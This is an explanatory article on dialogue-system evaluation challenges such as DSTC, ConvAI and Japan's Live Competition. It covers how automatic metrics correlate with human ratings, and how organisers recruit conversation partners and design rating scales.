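# Shared evaluation tracks for dialogue systems and how automatic metrics compare with human scores

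## What these challenges compare, and why they began

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person. Task-oriented systems help the person complete something, such as a restaurant booking, while open-domain systems chat about anything. Researchers compare both kinds in shared tracks, which are challenges where many teams use the same data, follow the same rules and have their entries scored in the same way. For open-domain entries, the organisers usually ask people to rate what the system said and also run automatic metrics, which are programs that score the quality of a response or a whole conversation.

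Because a track collects both automatic and human scores for the same material, it also tests the metrics. The result matters most between competitions. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* that human rating is slow and expensive, so research groups usually keep it for the final evaluation and use automatic metrics to choose designs and settings until then. If the metric ranks systems differently from people, a group can work in the wrong direction for months before anyone notices.

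### From bus timetables to open chat

Much of the evidence comes from the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series that started in 2013 as the Dialog State Tracking Challenge. A dialogue state tracker is the part of a task-oriented system that keeps a running estimate of what the user wants. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a tourist information line. The system asks which part of town the user wants, the user answers "The north uh area", and the top guess after speech recognition is a request for North African food. The tracker has to record area = north despite this error.

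Before the challenge, every group tested its tracker on its own domain, with its own components and measures, so nobody could tell whose method was better. The organisers therefore created a common test. They released a development set of labelled conversations, which teams could tune on, and some months later a test set whose labels they kept hidden. Teams had a week to return their trackers' output. About nine teams entered each of the first three rounds. In the second round, the best trackers reached roughly 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Speech errors limited the highest possible accuracy to 85 per cent.

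Those percentages depend on an answer key, in which an annotator records what the user wants at each turn so that the tracker's output can be marked right or wrong. From the sixth edition, when the organisers changed the name and began to run several tracks in parallel, some tracks had no such key. The timeline below follows the history in *Overview of the Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Gunasekara, Kim and colleagues) and the list of tracks on the DSTC website.

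| Edition | Year | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| DSTC1 | 2013 | State tracking for bus timetables |
| DSTC2, DSTC3 | 2014 | State tracking for restaurants, then for tourist information |
| DSTC4, DSTC5 | 2015, 2016 | State tracking in conversations between people, then across languages |
| DSTC6 | 2017 | New name; one track asks for free-form replies to customers on Twitter |
| DSTC7, DSTC8 | workshops 2019, 2020 | Selecting and generating replies, talk about video, tasks across several domains |
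| DSTC9 | workshop 2021 | Among four tracks, open-domain systems that chat with real users |
| DSTC10, DSTC11 | workshop 2022; 2023 | Among five tracks each, one for metrics of open-domain chat |
| DSTC12 | 2025 | Metrics for whole conversations, and safety detection |

### One opening, many good replies

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what goes wrong when there is no single correct reply. One speaker asks, "Why don't we go see a movie?" The recorded human reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A system answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Most readers would accept either reply. But BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the word sequences a text shares with a human-written one, and it gives the system's reply zero because the two replies have no words in common.

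BLEU is a reference-based metric, meaning that it compares the system's response with a reference response written by a person. In translation, the source sentence limits what a good answer can look like, but very little does so in chat, where one opening can have many good replies. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) names this one-to-many relation as the major difficulty in evaluating open-domain dialogue systems.

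One response is to collect more references. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) added several human replies per opening to a test set of everyday conversations, and several metrics then agreed more closely with human judgement. It is doubtful how much this helps. The Twitter track at DSTC6 scored 19 system outputs against 11 references for each reply (Hori and Hori, 2017, *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*). The output with the highest BLEU score, 0.276, also had the lowest human rating, 2.99 out of 5, while the others were rated between 3.31 and 3.54. (Its team filed no system description, so the result is unofficial.) When the organisers scored the crowd workers' references against the remaining ones, they got BLEU values of 0.25 to 0.28, so the lowest-rated output did about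 as well on BLEU as human replies.

Yeh and colleagues define a metric as a function that scores a system's response using the conversation so far and a human reference, and they call it reference-free if it doesn't need the reference. An unusual but sensible reply then doesn't lose points for differing from the reference. Reference-free metrics usually rely on a trained language model, and the current form is the language-model judge, a large language model prompted to rate the response or conversation. The training data can still favor some acceptable replies over others, because any collection of conversations covers only some topics and only a few of the replies that would be acceptable.

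In static evaluation, each system produces one response to each of the same prewritten openings. In interactive evaluation, people hold whole conversations with the system and the organisers score those. Reference-based metrics can't be used for interactive evaluation, because nobody can write a reference in advance for a conversation that hasn't happened yet. Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, argue for interactive evaluation because static tests miss consistency, depth on a topic and recovery from errors. A system that writes only the next line never has to follow on from its own earlier responses. But interactive evaluation gives organisers less control. Users may give one system harder conversations than another, and organisers can only hope that collecting many conversations evens this out. Some tracks use a user simulator, a program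 that plays the human side, which costs less but leaves open whether people would have behaved the same way.

### Putting a number on agreement

To compare a metric with human raters, organisers compute a correlation between the two lists of scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation has the same range but looks only at order: it is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Where no two items tie, it reduces to

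ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Take five invented systems, with average human ratings from 1 to 5 and metric scores from 0 to 1.

| System | Human score | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 0.61 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.6 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
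| D | 3.1 | 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2.8 | 0.40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation of the same scores is also 0.80. If B's metric score rose from 0.70 to 0.95, the ranks and the Spearman correlation would stay the same, but Pearson would fall to 0.63. Spearman can also drop sharply when the metric misplaces a single system. If the metric put A last but kept the other four in the right order, the squared differences would be 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, and ρ would be 0.

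### The 2016 study

By the mid-2010s, dialogue researchers were reporting progress using BLEU and similar metrics borrowed from translation and summarisation. Liu and colleagues checked whether the scores agreed with human opinion. They took 20 openings from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats, and gave each opening five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from dialogue models and one from a human writer. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded two raters who agreed too little with the others, then correlated the human scores with those of nine metrics.

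On Twitter, the best metric was BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs. Its Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.36. On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the researchers split the human raters into two random groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

That last figure slightly overstates how closely people agree, because it compares one group of raters with another. Inter-annotator agreement, which measures how closely individuals rate the same item, was only moderate, with a median Cohen's kappa of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between people and the metrics is still wide, and even the 0.36 fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common function words, which carry little of a reply's meaning. Metrics that compare word meanings failed in other ways. In one example,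 a speaker had never felt sadder, and these metrics gave a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you", probably because "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome", a word in the reference.

This study is small, with 100 replies per dataset and one reference for each opening, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that more references or a larger test set might help. But a fifth of the replies were random lines, which should have made good and bad replies easy to separate.

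I think the most useful warning in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* is about score differences that look solid. The paper also reports average scores for whole models. On Ubuntu, one model averaged 0.58 and another 0.13 on one of the word-meaning metrics, with margins of error of 0.003.

A laboratory that looked only at those averages would have seen a clear winner, but the metric was not reliably related to human scores for single replies in the same data.

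### Replies, conversations and systems

The 2016 correlations all concern single replies, whereas a leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores. Agreement between metric and human scores can be much closer in one case than in the other. Turn-level correlation compares the two sets of scores across single responses, dialogue-level correlation compares them across whole conversations, and system-level correlation compares them across systems, using each system's average. In the invented table below, three systems answer the same three openings. Each cell gives the human score followed by the metric score, both on a scale from 1 to 9.

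| System | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Opening 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 |
| B | 8 / 2 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| C | 7 / 7 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

The squared rank differences across the nine replies add up to 90, so the turn-level Spearman correlation is 1 − 540/720 = 0.25. Across the three system averages, the correlation is 1. The metric scores most replies too high or too low, but these errors cancel within each system.

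Even the low-level figure depends on how it is calculated. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which deals with story completion, correlates the systems' scores separately for each sample and then averages the correlations. For the table above, the correlations for the three openings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the average is 0.

Real data show the same pattern. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, in machine translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores is above 0.9 at system level and below 0.5 for single segments. Yeh and colleagues found that METEOR, a word-matching metric, had a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.39 at turn level and 0.90 at system level on one set of rated chat replies. On the DSTC9 conversations, the reference-free metric FlowScore had correlations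 of 0.14 at dialogue level and 0.90 at system level.

So a metric may be good enough to rank systems but nearly useless for picking the better of two replies. Averaging over many replies cancels a metric's errors only when they affect all systems alike. If the metric consistently overrates one system's style, averaging over more replies just makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Tracks for systems and tracks for metrics

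In some tracks, the dialogue systems themselves compete. In DSTC9's interactive track, for example, teams submitted systems, human ratings determined the final ranking, and the organisers also computed automatic metrics. The comparison between metrics and human ratings was a by-product, and a system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are entries. Mehri and colleagues had 33 submissions in the static part and 11 systems, including two baselines, in the interactive part.

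Other tracks rank metrics. The organisers supply conversations, withhold the human ratings of the test set, and rank each submitted metric by its correlation with those ratings. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes the DSTC10 track, in which nine teams took part. For DSTC12, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues asked for scores on ten qualities of a conversation, including empathy and relevance, and tested the entries on 120 conversations between students and six chatbots (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025). These tracks use human ratings where the first state-tracking challenges had an answer key. Ratings are noisier because two people can rate the same conversation differently without either being wrong, and that noise limits how high any metric can score.

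## Getting people to talk to the systems

Organisers of a track for open-domain systems have to choose early between static and interactive evaluation. A static test needs nobody to talk to the systems, but for an interactive one they have to find people, give them a reason to talk, and decide whether those people or someone else will do the scoring. DSTC9's interactive track tried both kinds of test, in two sub-tasks.

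### Replies to fixed openings

Sub-task 1 took its openings from Topical-Chat, a collection of 11,319 written conversations between people who had relevant facts to hand at each turn. For each opening, the organisers gave the systems the fact that seemed to fit best, and each system wrote the next line. Teams could train on any public data.

Mehri and colleagues collected human ratings throughout the challenge as well as at the end, to avoid a repeat of ConvAI2, a 2018 competition where the system with the best automatic scores lost to another when people judged them. In each round, they drew 30 pairs of an opening and a reply, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, rated each pair. For the final ranking, they used the same 100 openings for every submission so that no system would benefit from getting easier ones.

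A team could probably learn from thirty pairs whether its system was broken, but not much more. The top 30 systems in the final results all scored between 4.08 and 4.28 on a five-point scale, and 30 replies are hardly enough to detect differences that small.

### DialPort and the Facebook advertisement

For sub-task 2, the organisers put all 11 systems on DialPort, a website where the public can chat in text with research systems. They advertised it on Facebook to English speakers aged 18 or over and did not pay visitors. Buttons beside the conversation let visitors like, dislike or correct a reply, or write a comment.

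Mehri and colleagues aimed for at least 200 conversations per system. With an advertising budget of $2,500, they gathered 4,651 conversations, after removing some for offensive terms. They then kept only the 2,960 that had at least four turns, where a turn is one message from each side. This removed 36 per cent of the conversations but only 8 per cent of the turns, so most of the people excluded had left after a message or two.

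The advertising cost was about 84 cents per usable conversation, and the organisers put it at less than a dollar. That is cheap, but it covers only finding the visitors. A grant from the US National Science Foundation supported DialPort. The scores that decided the ranking came from Mechanical Turk workers, not the visitors. Three workers read and rated each finished conversation, and their pay was an additional cost.

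Visitors also left 3,829 pieces of feedback, mostly likes and dislikes. Mehri and colleagues say this amounts to over 20 per cent of the turns and take it as evidence that users will help without a reward. Their own totals give a lower figure. The 4,651 conversations contain 41,640 turns, so the feedback amounts to about 9 per cent of turns, or 18 per cent if that total counts each side's messages separately. Either rate is still respectable for people who had only clicked on an advertisement.

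### Volunteers, paid workers and students

The first ConvAI competition, in 2017, also relied on volunteers. Ten systems took part, and more than 1,500 people produced over 4,000 conversations, according to *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019). *The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes how the competition worked. A volunteer on the messaging service Telegram received a paragraph from a news article and discussed it with a partner, without knowing whether the partner was a person or a program. Volunteers could vote individual messages up or down, and at the end they rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

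Hiding the partner's identity gave the organisers a human score to compare with the systems' scores. People averaged 3.8 and the best system 2.746. But it also meant that many volunteers talked to each other instead of to a system. In the data from an early round, 2,337 of the 2,778 conversations were between two people, and only 441 tested a system. The total number of conversations in such a competition can therefore overstate the evidence about the systems.

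For ConvAI2 the organisers dropped the articles, which had bored some participants, and asked the person and the system to play characters from short invented descriptions and get to know each other. Mechanical Turk workers held 100 paid conversations with each finalist, and volunteers chatted with the systems on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. The volunteers' conversations were less often long and consistent than the paid workers', and their ratings tended to be lower.

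Dinan and colleagues then discarded the volunteers' results, so the paid workers alone decided the grand prize. Many of the volunteers' chats were senseless, offensive or unrelated to the instructions, and the organisers had no systematic way to separate them from the good ones. In one of their examples, a volunteer typed "Bye" over and over and then gave the system 5 out of 5. Another volunteer had a sensible exchange about dogs and ice hockey and gave 4.

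DSTC9 had some protection against users who weren't serious. It removed offensive and very short conversations, and other people did the scoring, so these users could not give a system full marks themselves. But a long string of "Bye" could still pass both filters, and a rater would then have to judge how well the system answered nonsense.

Universities can also recruit their own students. For DSTC12, Mendonça and colleagues asked undergraduates to chat for about 15 turns and then fill in a survey. In the two later rounds of collection, which include the whole test set, they randomly assigned each student a chatbot and one of six topics, such as finding an apartment, asking for help with late homework, or talking about something silly. Set topics make the conversations easier to compare, since no chatbot gets all the hard subjects. But the scores then measure only how chatbots handle six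 subjects set against American-style student life, which is much narrower than open-domain chat.

Paying participants allows even more control. *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems* (2021) paid 32 crowd workers 300 yen (about three dollars) per conversation to each talk to all 25 systems, which produced 800 conversations for about $2,400. DSTC9 spent nearly the same amount on advertising and got 2,960 conversations, although the Japanese workers' fee also covered the ratings.

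### Recruits and real callers

Mehri and colleagues give another reason for preferring unpaid users. People paid to chat may do only the minimum needed to collect their money, whereas real users care more about the outcome and so have longer, more meaningful conversations. They cite *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) for the problems with paid users. The results of that study, which examined a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh, only partly support the argument.

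The researchers brought 39 paid recruits into a laboratory, gave each three journeys to ask about, and compared 102 of their calls with 200 calls from the public. The recruits had longer conversations, used more words per turn, and completed 80.7 per cent of their calls, against 67 per cent for the public. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to look up an answer and then gave one, whether or not the answer was right. Members of the public interrupted more and asked for help more often, and a fifth of their opening utterances contained only background noise.

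So these recruits did more than the minimum, and Ai and colleagues suggest that they were more patient and tried harder than real callers. But the recruits sat in a laboratory, and anonymous crowd workers at home may behave differently. A longer call is also no better for someone waiting for a bus. The study supports the more modest conclusion that recruits and real users behave differently, and that a design that suits one group may not suit the other.

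Results from recruited testers and from the public can differ enough to change a ranking. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues) tested competing systems for the same bus information line, first with recruited testers, most of them speech researchers, and then with the public. The table gives the share of calls in which the caller got a correct answer.

| System | Recruited testers | Public |
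|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

SYS3 won easily among the testers but fell behind SYS4 among real callers. Both gaps between the two systems are about two and a half times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Speech recognition seems to account for much of the change. Both systems misrecognized about 28 per cent of the testers' words. With the public, the error rate rose to 42.5 per cent for SYS3 but only to 35.7 per cent for SYS4, which asked for one piece of information at a time and so probably drew simpler answers.

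This is good evidence for testing a system on the people who will use it, but weaker evidence for DSTC9's method. The callers in Pittsburgh wanted bus information, while DialPort's visitors had followed an advertisement, and one of them told the winning system that he was chatting with a bot because office work could be boring. Unlike paid workers, these visitors come and go as they please, but it is hard to say which future users they represent. DSTC9 also used text chat, so it had no speech recognition errors, which were the main cause of the reversal in Pittsburgh.

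### The Live Competition in Japan

Japan's Dialogue System Live Competition, which began in 2018, has two groups judge its best systems. *What Did We Learn from the Dialogue System Live Competition?* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2020) describes the first two editions. In the preliminary round, crowd workers chatted with each system once on Telegram and rated it from 1 to 5. There were up to 30 workers in 2018 and up to 50 in 2019. The top three systems then went to a live event, where a chosen speaker talked to each one in front of an audience of dialogue researchers and developers, who gave their own ratings. The organisers hoped that researchers who watched the same failures together would agree on what to fix.

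The main question was how much the rater would like to talk to the system again. In 2019 the organisers added a second track, in which systems had to act out a given situation and raters judged how human-like the conversation was.

| Track | System | Crowd workers' rank | Audience's rank (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (1 is the best score) | NTTdocomo | 1 | 2 (3.06) |
| | NTTCS | 2 | 1 (2.81) |
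| | teamzunko | 3 | 3 (3.48) |
| 2019, open (5 is the best score) | TokoChanTeam | 1, tied | 1 (3.61) |
| | UEC (Tripia) | 1, tied | 3 (2.81) |
| | NTTCS | 3 | 2 (3.28) |
| 2019, situation (5 is the best score) | OUHRI | 1 | 1 (3.70) |
| | Organisers' baseline | 2 | 3 (3.23) |
| | NTTCS (another team) | 3 | 2 (3.48) |

The Tripia entry ignored everything the user typed and sent 16 prewritten messages about travel in a fixed order. The rules set the length of a conversation at 16 system messages. Its maker, Inaba, reports in *雑談対話システムをどう評価すべきか* ("How should we evaluate chat systems?") that the crowd workers gave it an average of 4.20 out of 5. The script led the conversation by asking questions and inviting agreement, so almost any answer from the user seemed to fit, and it filled the gaps with trivia about the health benefits of holidays. The organisers' baseline in the situation track worked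 the same way. Like Tripia, it got through the preliminary round and then came last with the audience.

According to Inaba, one conversation per rater can't show whether a system can say anything else. Higashinaka and colleagues agree that a preliminary round with repeated conversations might have caught the trick. The weakness isn't limited to crowd workers. DSTC9's raters each read finished conversations, and a rater who sees only one from a given system can't tell that the next user got the same lines.

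The live events included too few conversations per system to show that an expert audience is the better judge. In 2018 each finalist held two live conversations, with about 100 people scoring each. NTTCS led NTTdocomo clearly in the first, at 2.69 to 3.18, but the two were almost level in the second, at 2.93 and 2.95. In 2019 each system had only one live conversation. About 100 scores measure quite precisely what the audience thought of one conversation, but they are weak evidence of how the next would have gone. Japanese-language teachers who watched the same two 2018 systems at a conference also preferred NTTCS.

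The competition has kept this two-stage form. From the fifth edition, in 2022, the systems spoke aloud through an animated character. *The Dialogue System Live Competition 7* (Sato, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seventh edition, in 2025, had 14 teams in its situation track and eight in its task-completion track. In the situation track, 23 to 33 people talked to each system in the preliminary round, and the top three systems then held two conversations each with experts at the live event, according to *Analyzing Dialogue System Behavior in a Specific Situation Requiring Interpersonal Consideration* (Takahashi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025).

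### Giving every system the same kind of user

Mehri and colleagues ran all the systems at the same time and collected many conversations for each, to keep users from judging one system more harshly than another.

Hosting the systems at the same time prevents changes in the audience from distorting the comparison, provided that every system gets the same mix of visitors at any given hour. A Facebook advertisement may reach different people on a weekday morning than on a Saturday night. If one system had been online in the first week and another in the second, a difference between the visitors would have looked like a difference between the systems. Random assignment would ensure the same mix, but Mehri and colleagues do not say how DialPort matched visitors to systems.

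Black and colleagues had the systems take turns. Each system answered the bus line for two days at a time during July and August 2010, until it had served 14 days with an equal share of weekdays and weekends. Anyone who called twice on the same day reached the same system both times.

Larger samples reduce the effect of chance on a system's average rating. If differences between users shift a conversation's rating by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a system's average over n conversations is 1/√n, and that of the gap between two systems is √2 times as large. DSTC12 had 120 test conversations for six chatbots, or 20 each, which would give the gap a standard error of about 0.32. DSTC9's final scoring used 200 per system, which would reduce it to 0.10 and make a lead of 0.3 points fairly safe. But the systems that DSTC9 ranked sixth to ninth were only 0.04 points apart,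 and a different set of users could easily have changed their order.

Organisers who pay participants can learn more from fewer conversations by having the same people talk to every system, as the Japanese experiment with 32 workers did, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores alike. The fifth Live Competition instead recruited about 50 crowd workers separately for each system (Higashinaka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025, *DSLCMM*), so an unusually strict group could lower one system's scores.

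Simultaneous hosting and a large sample don't correct for differences that arise after the conversation begins. Two systems may start with the same mix of visitors, but if one is dull, its impatient visitors leave within three turns and DSTC9's four-turn rule drops their conversations. The dull system's score is then based only on conversations with the patient visitors who stayed, so it is probably too high. The rule removed 1,691 conversations in all, and counting how many each system lost would show how much this matters.

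## Asking people how good a conversation was

After collecting the conversations, Mehri and colleagues had people score single replies with one questionnaire and whole conversations with another. They gave these raters a definition of each quality, with examples of every possible answer.

| Scale | Questions about a single reply | Questions about a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Interesting? Engaging? Specific or generic? Relevant? Semantically appropriate? Fluently written? | Coherent, with a good flow? Able to recover from errors? Diverse? Deep on its topics? Likeable? Seems to understand the user? Flexible and adaptable? Informative? Inquisitive? |
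| 0 or 1 | Correct, or a misunderstanding? Understandable? | Consistent in the information it gives? |
| 1 to 5 | Overall impression | Overall impression |

The ranking depended only on the raters' overall impression, so contradictions lowered a system's rank only if raters also gave it a lower overall score. In the interactive sub-task, the systems' averages ranged from 3.60 to 4.15.

### The FED study

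Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had written the questions for an earlier study, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*. Its data and metric are both called FED, for fine-grained evaluation of dialog. They used 124 text conversations: 40 between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five Mechanical Turk workers read each one, without knowing who or what had written the replies, and rated three of the replies and then the whole conversation. For most questions, they chose "no", "somewhat" or "yes", scored 1 to 3. The consistency question had no middle option because Mehri and Eskenazi reasoned that a system either contradicts itself or doesn't.

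The results are a good reason to ask about whole conversations separately from single replies. Meena's single replies averaged 4.19 for overall impression, compared with 3.85 for replies by people. For whole conversations, people scored higher, at 4.60 compared with Meena's 4.11.

### Participants or outside readers

DSTC9's raters read other people's conversations. At DSTC12, the students who talked to the chatbots filled in the survey themselves. Mendonça and colleagues asked them, for example, how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them and whether it had genuine empathy. A participant can answer such questions from experience, while a reader has to guess what the person wanted and whether the reply helped. But each conversation has only one participant, so organisers can't check that person's score against another or average out an unusually strict rater, as they can by hiring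 several readers.

They may need several. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. They then estimated how much of the variation in the ratings came from the conversations themselves, and not from the raters or chance. For a single reader, this share was 0.30 for satisfaction but only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. For the average of about five readers, the shares rose to 0.69 and 0.41. The increase follows a standard formula. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

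kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

These conversations were between two people, and nobody asked the participants for their opinion. The study therefore measures how well readers agree with one another, but not whether they are right about what the participants felt.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared readers with participants directly, using 400 conversations with four chatbots. The 46 students who had held the conversations rated them, as did 32 crowd workers. Eight outside students and three chatbot developers each rated some of them. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the ratings with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

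Participants' ratings of overall quality had low agreement with those of crowd workers (alpha of 0.23) and outside students (0.28). Crowd workers who read the same conversation agreed hardly any better with one another (0.29). So most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between individual raters, and little from whether they took part in the conversation or read it.

The choice of group mattered less for comparing chatbots. Finch and colleagues found that, on rating scales, the gaps participants, outside students and crowd workers saw between each pair of chatbots rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The developers saw the largest gaps. The similarity among the other three groups supports DSTC9's use of readers, although four chatbots are a small sample.

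Finch and colleagues also recommend outside readers for the more objective qualities, because the two groups of non-expert readers agreed most closely on consistency. But both groups were reading transcripts, so they could have missed the same things.

Organisers can also pay people both to chat with a system and to rate the conversation. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) did this with crowd workers in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, collecting ratings straight after each conversation and using checks to catch careless workers. The timing may still affect the result. When Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate each reply as well as the whole conversation, ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of early ones.

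### Scores or choices

A rater can score one system or choose the better of two. Smith and colleagues compared these methods in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They tested BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), against three versions that they expected to be worse. The table shows how often each method favoured the full model when the question was which chatbot people would rather talk to.

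| Weaker version | Choosing a reply at every turn | Choosing between two conversations | Scoring whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to give shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Only 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| No training on dialogue data | 93% | 70% | 71% |

Each method came out best once. Raters noticed the difference in length most easily when they saw two conversations side by side, and they noticed replies that made little sense most easily while they were having a conversation themselves. The turn-by-turn figures look somewhat better than the raw choices because they leave out the first turn and count only which model won more turns in each conversation. Without that counting rule, the 93 per cent figure would be 82 per cent.

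Smith and colleagues found that scores also depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online, so the team ran all four models at the same time. Asking raters to choose between two systems protects against this effect because each rater judges both on the same day. Organisers who use scores can get much the same protection by mixing conversations from every system into each day's work.

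For a track with many entries, the number of comparisons is the bigger problem. DSTC9's 11 interactive systems form 55 pairs, and its 33 static submissions form 528. Organisers don't have to compare every pair, but they still need many judgements. The DSTC10 organisers reused a dataset in which people had chosen between replies to 200 short prompts. Comparing the 13 systems and human baselines in it had taken more than 33,000 judgements. To test metrics on this dataset, the organisers first had to convert the choices into a win ratio for each reply.

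Scores were also steadier than choices when Finch and colleagues changed the group of raters, and they were the practical option for DSTC9 given its number of entries. The five-point scale is easier to question, because *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) reports more consistent ratings from a continuous scale than from a scale with a few fixed points or from picking the best and worst replies. Ji and colleagues also used a continuous scale, labeled only at its ends.

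### One score or many

Developers can learn what to work on by asking people about each quality separately. In the FED study, for instance, Meena trailed people most on topic depth, scoring 2.28 to their 2.78, and almost matched them on coherence.

Raters don't always distinguish between the qualities, though. Müller and colleagues found that 13 of their 18 qualities fell into three closely correlated groups. Raters answered the questions about satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy something almost as if they were a single question. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the specific answers, and recommend asking about fewer qualities.

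Mehri and Eskenazi tried to find which qualities matter most by predicting the overall score from the other answers. For whole conversations, likeability came first with 12.0 per cent of the total importance and consistency last with 7.9 per cent. Equal shares among the ten qualities would be 10 per cent each. These percentages are poor evidence that all ten qualities matter, because they come from the softmax, a formula that gives every quality a positive share, even one that has no effect on the prediction.

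Another option is to replace broad questions with narrow ones. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) asked workers to mark whether each chatbot turn in a conversation showed a particular behaviour, such as ignoring what the user had just said or contradicting an earlier statement. Workers first practised on three conversations with known answers and could take part only if they made few mistakes on the last one. The researchers concluded that these labels are better suited to measuring separate qualities than scores or choices are. But their 16 labels required eight passes through each conversation, and a track's organisers would still have to decide how much each behaviour counts, which DSTC9's overall score leaves to each rater.

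### What an agreement of 0.58 means

Mehri and colleagues describe agreement between the three raters of each reply as strong, with a Spearman correlation of 0.58. They report 0.57 for whole conversations. They calculated both figures by comparing each rating to the mean, so how to interpret them depends on whether that mean includes the rating itself.

Suppose that every rater's scores have a variance of 1 and that any two raters correlate at r. If the mean covers all three ratings, the covariance between one rating and the mean is (1 + 2r)/3: the rating contributes 1/3 through itself, and each of the other two contributes r/3. The variance of the mean is also (1 + 2r)/3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

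correlation with the mean = √((1 + 2r)/3)

If the raters answered at random, r would be 0 and the result would be √(1/3), or about 0.577. DSTC9's figures would then be almost exactly what unrelated ratings produce.

If the mean covers only the other two raters, its covariance with the rating is r and its variance is (1 + r)/2. The correlation becomes

r × √(2/(1 + r))

A value of 0.58 now requires an r of about 0.50, which is decent agreement for such a subjective task. By the reliability formula above, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of 0.75. (Both derivations use Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation on a scale with many tied scores would differ slightly.)

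The DSTC9 paper says only that each rating was compared with "the mean", without specifying whether the mean included that rating. The FED study, which has the same first author and used the same kind of calculation, contradicts itself on this. The caption to its agreement figures says that each rating was compared with "the mean of the other annotations", but the main text describes a mean over all five, or over four if an outlier was removed.

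*FineD-Eval* (2022), which tests a metric on 2,200 of the DSTC9 conversations, gives the agreement for each of the 11 questions but doesn't explain the calculation either. The values run from 0.562 for diversity to 0.585 for consistency, all within 0.015 of 0.577. In the FED study, agreement on the same questions varied from 0.56 to 0.84. It would be odd if people agreed equally well on whether a chatbot is likeable and whether it contradicts itself. One would expect near-identical values around 0.577 from ratings with almost nothing in common.

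The ratings can't be pure noise, however, because the metric in *FineD-Eval* correlates at 0.23 with the overall scores, about 11 times the standard error for 2,200 conversations. But a correlation between raters (r) of only about 0.02 would be enough to produce that result. The evidence leans towards very weak agreement, and anyone with the individual ratings could settle the question by correlating the raters in pairs.

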